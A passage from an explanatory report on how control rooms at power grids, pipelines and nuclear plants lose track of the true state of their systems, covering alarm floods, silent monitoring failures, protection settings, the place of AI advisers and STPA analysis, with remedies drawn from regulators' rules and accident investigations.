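The benefit is less certain for false status. At Marshall, Enbridge's staff already had the figures and a rule for interpreting them. An assistant could have repeated the rule, but it might equally have repeated the theory about a gap in the oil column, since staff had recorded that explanation for earlier alarms. Language models also introduce new errors. According to Khuhro, Alex Anderson of the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory told the July 2026 panel that the models invent data categories and give invalid answers when readings are out of date.

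Advice can't help once a collapse as fast as South Australia's or Spain's has started. An assistant that needs human approval would have to give its advice earlier, for example by recommending that Spanish operators reconnect more shunt reactors when voltages were unusual that morning. An agent that acts by itself could respond faster, but it would add unknown automatic behaviour to the control room and might leave operators only minutes to take over when it failed.

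Silent loss may be the hardest of the five to detect in a learned system. A timer could have caught FirstEnergy's stalled alarm program, but an AI adviser that has become less accurate because the grid changed keeps giving advice at the same rate and in the same confident style. To notice the decline, someone has to compare its advice with a conventional calculation or with what later happened on the grid.

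## Design measures and the evidence that they work

Most remedies for these failures are simpler than AI assistants and predate them. After the major accidents, investigators proposed changes to displays, alarms and procedures, and regulators turned some of these into rules. It is fairly easy to check whether companies followed a rule but much harder to tell whether it prevented accidents, because severe accidents are rare and companies tend to change several things at once.

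### Show the measured state, not the command

The relief valve light at Three Mile Island led to the most direct rule of this kind. In 1980 the NRC issued NUREG-0737, a list of changes that plants had to make after the accident. According to the NRC's *Reactor Coolant System Relief and Safety Valves*, item II.D.3 called for every licensed plant and licence applicant to show the position of its relief and safety valves in the control room. The signal could come from a detector on the valve or a reliable indication of flow in the pipe downstream of it.

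A position detector shows whether the valve moved, and a flow sensor shows whether fluid is still passing through it. If a display puts the command beside the measurement, operators can see at once when a valve has been commanded to close but is stuck open. At Three Mile Island, such a display would have shown the open valve from thirteen seconds into the accident.

A position detector can mislead too. When one phase of the generating station's breaker stayed closed, the auxiliary contact correctly showed the position of the mechanism but not that of the main contacts. Detectors also need power. The position lights for Fukushima Daiichi's condenser valves went dark when the tsunami flooded the batteries.

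By about 1990, companies had made 13,665 of the 13,863 changes in the post-accident plan that applied to their reactors, or 99 percent, according to the NRC. That figure covers the whole plan and measures compliance rather than quality. The plan told companies to review their control rooms, for which the NRC wrote human-factors guidelines called NUREG-0700. It also required them to install a safety parameter display, a screen with the few readings that operators need to judge whether the reactor is safe. *Experience in the review of utility control room design review* traces both requirements to the inquiries into the accident, which criticised the NRC for emphasising equipment and ignoring people. NRC staff examined the new screens at 57 reactors and found that a large share did not meet the requirements, according to the NRC's *Control Room Design*.

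About a decade after the accident, a National Academies panel on human-factors research argued that the industry had applied "purely technical solutions to human problems". The panel welcomed the better training, simulators, procedures and instruments, but thought that management, maintenance and shift work affected safety as much as control panels did. The Babcock & Wilcox engineer's warning supports this view, since it never reached the operators and a better valve light would not have changed that.

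Some owners of boiling-water reactors later questioned the valve indication as well. In the BWR Owners' Group's *Regulatory Relaxation for the Post Accident SRV Position Indication System* (2004), they reviewed the benefits of a separate position signal and sought a looser requirement. A sensor costs much less than rebuilding a control room, but the owners have to test and maintain it for decades.

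Companies changed training, procedures and instruments at the same time, so accident statistics can't show how much the valve indication improved safety. The accident itself is still the best argument for it.

### Make monitoring tools report their own failure

The 2003 blackout eventually led NERC to require monitors that notify operators when their alarm program fails. *TOP-010-1* applies this requirement to transmission operators and organisations that balance supply and demand, and *IRO-018-1(i)* extends it to reliability coordinators. NERC's *Standards Authorization Request Justification* (2015), which lists the 2003 blackout and a 2011 outage in the American Southwest as background, came 12 years after FirstEnergy's alarms stopped.

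NERC's *Technical Rationale for Reliability Standard TOP-010-1(i)* (2020) gives two examples of a suitable monitor for an alarm program. With a heartbeat, the alarm program sends a signal at regular intervals, and the monitor raises a warning if the signal stops. A watchdog is a timer that the alarm program has to keep resetting. In either case, the monitor must keep working if the alarm program stalls. An earlier draft called for an "independent" monitor, but NERC dropped the word, so the monitor may be part of the same software system.

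A monitor on the same computers is probably good enough for a case like FirstEnergy's. The alarm program stalled at 14:14 and the second of its two servers did not fail until 14:54, so the monitor would have had 40 minutes to warn someone. The choice of signal matters more than where the monitor runs. A heartbeat from a healthy part of the alarm program could have continued while the part that handled alarms was stuck. FirstEnergy's diagnostics had similarly counted the stalled program as running.

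A better test sends a signal through the whole alarm chain. For example, a dummy switch could change position every minute, and the monitor would check for the matching alarm within 15 seconds. Operators would not see the test alarm, only a warning if it failed to arrive. At FirstEnergy, the warning would have come by about 14:16, 49 minutes before the Harding–Chamberlin line tripped. A timer on ordinary alarms would have taken about half an hour to detect the failure.

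The standard also covers false status. Companies must have criteria for spotting bad readings, such as values outside a plausible range, values that have stopped updating, and values typed in by hand, and must mark these readings for operators, for example with a colour code. A similar provision covers the results of the state estimator and contingency analysis. That provision could have helped the utility whose state estimator kept solving with frozen readings.

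Companies still lose monitoring tools. PJM (2025) summarises a case in which a communication failure between control centres left an operator without monitoring and control. The lessons included stricter heartbeat checks and redundancy across several computers to avoid "split-brain logic", which can occur when the link breaks between two computers that back each other up. Neither can detect whether the other has failed or only the link has, so both may take charge, or neither. With three computers, the two that can still reach each other form a majority and keep running. In June 2026, NERC's *Lessons Learned Posted* (2026) announced another lesson, on a SCADA failover, the switch from a main system to its backup.

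The rule exists to make losses known, not to prevent them, so these cases don't show that it has failed. Companies can prove compliance with operator logs, computer printouts or system specifications, but a specification proves only that the monitor exists. The useful measurement would be how long operators took to learn of a tool's failure before and after the rule. Complying probably costs little, since the monitor can be a program on computers the company already owns.

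### Limit and rank the alarms

On 24 July 1994 an explosion at the Texaco refinery at Milford Haven, in Wales, injured 26 people. A thunderstorm had disrupted the plant that morning. A valve stuck shut while the control system showed it as open. Over several hours liquid built up and overfilled the flare system, where a pipe broke. The Health and Safety Executive, Britain's safety regulator, found that the two operators had received 275 alarms in the last 10.7 minutes before the explosion. The plant's designers had given 87 percent of its 2,040 alarms high priority, so the ranking hardly helped the operators choose between them.

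The accident therefore combined a false status with alarm overload, and it helped to prompt the first widely used guidance on alarm rates. EEMUA 191, published in 1999 by a British association of industrial equipment users, gives these figures for one operator:

| Situation | Number of alarms | Assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Normal operation | Fewer than 1 in 10 minutes | Very likely acceptable |
| Normal operation | 1 in 5 minutes | Manageable |
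| Normal operation | 1 in 2 minutes | Probably too demanding |
| Normal operation | More than 1 a minute | Very likely unacceptable |
| First 10 minutes after an upset | Fewer than 10 | Should be manageable |
| First 10 minutes after an upset | 20 to 100 | Hard to cope with |
| First 10 minutes after an upset | More than 100 | Excessive |

ISA-18.2, an American standard from 2009, uses similar limits. About 150 alarms a day are very likely acceptable for one operator, and about 300 are the most that is manageable. More than ten in ten minutes count as a flood. About 80 percent of alarms should have low priority, 15 percent medium and 5 percent high. These are rules of thumb from industrial experience, and an operator who needs twenty minutes to deal with each alarm could be overloaded at a lower rate. Still, they put the earlier cases in proportion:

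| Case | Alarms | Average in 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Milford Haven, last 10.7 minutes | 275 | 257 |
| Washington Metro, whole control centre | 8,000 a week | 8 |
| Gramercy pipeline, leak alarms only, before the review | 150–200 a day | 1.0–1.4 |
| Gramercy pipeline, leak alarms only, after the review | 60 a day | 0.4 |

At Gramercy, leak alarms alone had used up the daily alarm allowance. The company's review removed at least 60 percent of them, which is the clearest measured result of alarm management among these cases. But when the NTSB closed the recommendation as acceptable, it did not address whether controllers then recognised real leaks sooner, or whether the company had also removed some useful warnings.

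The NTSB described several ways to reduce the number of alarms without raising thresholds. Software can suppress repeated alarms, alarms from out-of-service equipment, alarms the controller expects during a start-up, and multiple alarms caused by one fault. Controllers can still find the suppressed alarms in the log. One oil company sorted its alarms into three levels. Its controllers had to act on top-level alarms, which included any threat of a spill, and record what they did. Alarms also need clear wording. One controller showed investigators alarms with codes that helped the software manager but not the person running the pipeline.

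PHMSA made alarm management compulsory in 2009. It did not set any alarm rates. PHMSA's *Pipeline Safety*, which contains the rule and the agency's reasons, shows how much weaker the final version was than the proposal of the previous year:

| Proposal, 2008 | Final rule, 2009 |
|---|---|
| Check every SCADA point against the equipment in the field | Check points only when someone changes the equipment or the display |
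| Review alarms every week, including events that should have caused an alarm and did not | Each month, list safety-related points with false alarms, suppressed alarms or values entered by hand for too long |
| Review near misses | Review reportable accidents for control room causes |
| An executive certifies compliance every year | Companies submit their plans on request |

Industry associations had asked PHMSA to withdraw the proposal, calling it too broad and burdensome. PHMSA accepted that checking every point would cost a great deal and would seldom find a problem that normal work had not already revealed. That reasoning is more convincing for a pump that runs every day than for a device that seldom operates, such as an emergency valve, because staff have few chances to notice that the valve's display is wrong. Dropping the review of near misses was probably a greater loss, because near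 misses at Davis-Besse and near Rosslyn station had each revealed a fault that later contributed to a fatal or very costly accident.

PHMSA forecast that the rule would have a net benefit of about $6 million over ten years and that record-keeping alone would cost companies between $4.2 million and $5.8 million a year. The Marshall clean-up cost as much as more than 130 years of that record-keeping, so the net benefit estimate depends heavily on how many such spills the rule prevents.

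The Marshall spill happened five months after the rule took effect but more than a year before companies had to have their procedures ready. The rule probably would not have prevented the mistake. Enbridge's controllers weren't receiving too many alarms, and they already had yearly simulator training. A monthly list of false alarms might have led someone to ask why column separation kept setting them off, but it might also have strengthened the staff's belief that such alarms were false. A screen showing the volumes entering and leaving a section side by side, which one company in the NTSB's survey already used, would have addressed the mistake more directly.

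### Disclose protection settings and reveal small generators

Grid engineers knew about badly chosen disconnection settings long before the Iberian blackout. ENTSO-E (2013) warned that some countries had large amounts of small-scale generation whose settings did not match the grid's standard limits. Elexon's *Frequency Changes during Large Disturbances and their Impact on the Total System* (2013), a British consultation, proposed changing the settings that disconnect generators when the grid's frequency changes too quickly.

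If a storm cuts a village off from the grid, its solar panels should stop, because otherwise they could keep wires live that a repair crew believes are dead. The panels' electronics can't detect the broken line directly, so they use an unusual frequency as a sign that the village is cut off. A sensitive frequency setting protects the crew, but if thousands of panels share it, a disturbance elsewhere can switch them all off together. ENTSO-E reported that several countries, led by Germany and Italy, were revising their requirements to deal with this.

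The panel that investigated the Iberian blackout recommended that grid operators check generators' protection settings and that small solar installations be required to stay connected through short periods of high voltage, according to Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*. The panel also recommended that companies find the cause of any unexpected disconnection in normal operation and study small generators that control rooms can't observe. Such generators caused part of the 317-megawatt rise in net demand on Spain's local networks just before the collapse.

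Enlit's *Final ENTSO-E report sheds light on 'multiple factors' that caused Iberia blackout* (2026) adds that some plants measured voltage away from the point where they joined the grid, or disconnected without any delay. Where a plant measures voltage matters because voltage varies along its own cables. Suppose an inverter disconnects at 110 percent of normal voltage, and the voltage there is 3 percent higher than at the grid connection. The plant will disconnect when the connection point reaches only about 107 percent, but a grid operator who knows only the 110 percent figure will expect it to stay connected.

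The best evidence for correcting settings comes from South Australia, where wind farms whose limits on voltage dips had been raised stayed connected through the three faults of March 2017. This is close to a controlled test, because the old settings would have disconnected most of their turbines. It is evidence for the new settings, though disclosure allowed AEMO to ask for them.

Manufacturers may resist disclosing their control software because competitors could copy it. In ENTSO-E's *Public Consultation Feedback Report* (2026), an independent consultant complained that grid companies have to treat the manufacturers' controls as black boxes, so their studies don't match what the equipment does during faults. The consultant suggested tiered disclosure, in which manufacturers would share only the information that grid security requires. In South Australia, one sentence about the number of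 voltage dips would have been enough and would hardly have helped a competitor.

The Iberian recommendations are voluntary, and the panel is not responsible for checking whether anyone follows them. ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* describes the solutions as "already technologically deployable", and Red Eléctrica told reporters that Spain had already begun to adopt many of them. The panel found the causes so similar to those of a 2024 incident in southeast Europe that it amended two recommendations from the investigation of that incident. Earlier warnings about voltage therefore existed, but they did not cover a rise this fast.

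### Automate fast responses and report what they did

The clearest case for more automation is the switching of shunt reactors, which was too slow by hand in Spain. The panel recommended switching them automatically and having generators adjust their reactive power in response to the voltage. Its simulations indicated that larger reserves of reactive power could have prevented the cascade. More spinning machinery, which slows changes in frequency, would not have kept Spain and Portugal synchronized with the rest of Europe.

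Automation does not help if it responds to the wrong danger, as the schemes that disconnect customers did that day. These schemes can even worsen the power shortages they are meant to relieve. If a neighbourhood uses 10 megawatts while its rooftop solar produces 12, it sends 2 megawatts to the grid, and disconnecting it during a shortage takes those 2 megawatts away from everyone else. The panel therefore suggested that the schemes check the direction of flow before opening a breaker.

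Automatic controllers can also interfere with one another. If controllers at two neighbouring substations respond to the same rise in voltage, they may together connect too many reactors, lower the voltage too far, and then disconnect the reactors again. Engineers can prevent this by setting a different delay at each site and a band of voltages in which neither controller acts. But operators have to know these delays, or they may mistake a waiting controller for a failed one.

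Operators therefore need to be told briefly, for each automatic action, what the device did, what triggered it, and what it can still do. At Marshall, operators would have found it harder to explain away a message that gave the pressure and the reason the pumping station had shut itself down. The best evidence for this measure comes from the two Halden experiments on small automatic devices. Neither tested a process as fast as a voltage collapse, where such messages can help operators only before the collapse or during the recovery.

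### Keep an independent second source

A neighbouring company's telephone call, a wall map or a worker on site can contradict a faulty screen. Some rules now protect such sources. PHMSA requires pipeline companies to test their backup SCADA systems and their plans for running the line by hand every year. During the Iberian blackout, telephone systems failed at power plants and local distribution companies, although those of the main grid operators kept working. The Iberian panel recommended at least 24 hours of voice communication that does not rely on public networks. PJM's lessons included putting operations staff in the backup control centre during routine operation, so that someone is already there if the main centre loses its connection.

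PHMSA relied on the value of on-site staff when it exempted liquefied natural gas plants from its control room rule. Controllers at these plants can walk to the equipment within minutes, whereas a pipeline controller may be hundreds of miles away and able to monitor it only through SCADA.

In the pipeline spill reports from 2010 to 2012, the public and emergency responders noticed releases first more often than control rooms did. But the calls from residents near Marshall did not reach the controller. A direct line between emergency services and the pipeline's control room would cost very little and might have saved most of the 17 hours.

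A second source of information also has to keep working when the first one fails. A wall map at FirstEnergy would have shown the open line, but not if SCADA itself had stopped. Transelec had a second control centre, but its SCADA software would not restart when the company needed it.

Staff can also lose the benefit of an independent second source by checking it against the first, as FirstEnergy's operator did when AEP called about the Star–South Canton line. A sensible rule would be to test any contradiction with information that doesn't come from the first source. The operator could have asked AEP how much current its end of the line was carrying, which would have taken a minute. Applying this rule to every call would take time away from other work, so companies need to practise it before an emergency.

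### Where the measures conflict

Ranking alarms by how often they have proved true puts a rare true alarm from a device with a record of false ones near the bottom. The Washington Metro had effectively done this by classing all its track-circuit alarms as minor. It is better to rank alarms by how much harm would follow if they were true and how soon someone has to act. Under that rule, the alarms for undetected trains would have ranked high, but they came about 18 times an hour, and no controller can treat an alarm as urgent every three minutes. Ranking would have helped only after the Metro had repaired its worst circuits.

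Extra information can also overload people. If a substation sends 300 readings to the control room and its data link fails, an alarm for every reading that stops updating would produce 300 alarms at once. One alarm for the link, with a colour change on each reading, gives operators the same facts. Alarms are best kept for information that should interrupt people, and anything they need only when they look at a reading can be shown on the reading itself.

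PHMSA applied its display standard only to new or replaced screens because retraining controllers who had learned the old ones could confuse them. The concern is reasonable, since nuclear operators build many of their own habits and cues around the panels they have. But a company that rarely replaces its screens can then keep a poor design for decades, so it is better to find flaws before operators have learned to work around them.

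### Finding a missing feedback path before an accident

Leveson's theory has led to System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method for examining a design in advance. In an invented example, a grid company plans to replace the manual switching of four shunt reactors at a substation with an automatic controller. The controller will connect a reactor when the voltage is too high, and operators can block it while a crew works on the equipment. The control room already receives the voltage and the positions of the four breakers, and the designers think this is enough.

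The analysts begin with the loss they want to prevent, a blackout, and the hazard that could lead to it, a voltage so high that generators disconnect. Then they draw the control loops. The operator sends "block" and "unblock" to the controller, the controller sends "connect" and "disconnect" to the breakers, and readings travel back. Next they ask how each command could be unsafe:

| How the command could be unsafe | Example |
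|---|---|
| It is missing | The controller does not connect a reactor although the voltage is high |
| It does harm | The controller connects a reactor when the voltage is already low |
| Its timing is wrong | The controller connects a reactor after generators have begun to disconnect |
| It ends too soon | The controller disconnects a reactor while the voltage is still high |

Finally, they look for causes and check what the operators would see in each case. For the missing command, the analysts list three possible causes:

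1. A breaker has jammed. The control room sees an open breaker and a high voltage, but it can't tell that the controller tried to close it.
2. All four reactors are already connected. The control room sees four closed breakers, so an operator can work out that no capacity is left.
3. A crew finished its work last week and nobody unblocked the controller. Until the voltage rises, the control room sees open breakers and a normal voltage, exactly as it would with a working controller that has nothing to do.

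The third case is a loss that operators aren't alerted to, like the one in 2003 when a MISO analyst forgot to switch the state estimator's trigger back on. In a collapse as fast as Spain's, operators who discovered the blocked controller only when the voltage rose would be too late. The analysts have found that the operator gets no feedback on the controller's mode. The company can fix this by showing "blocked" or "active" on the screen and making each block expire unless someone renews it. The first case needs a signal that the controller has sent a command and the breaker has not moved. The company can make both changes before it builds anything.

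The analysis takes staff time but no equipment. It does not require anyone to estimate how likely each failure is, but without those estimates the resulting list gives a company little help in deciding which failures to fix first. Analysts can examine only the loops they know about. An analysis of South Australia's wind farms might have raised the question of when a turbine would stop even though the voltage was within its limits, but only the manufacturers could have answered it. The method therefore works best when companies disclose their settings.

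Joe and colleagues show that the nuclear industry was still at an early stage of using STPA for this purpose in 2023. They applied the backward-looking version of Leveson's method to the diesel generator that started unintentionally, and left STPA for the next stage of the project. An analysis of a known incident can't show that the analysts would have found the flaw beforehand. A fairer test would give them the design documents of a system that later failed, without the accident report. It would count how often they found the path that led to the failure, and how many other paths they found that never caused trouble.
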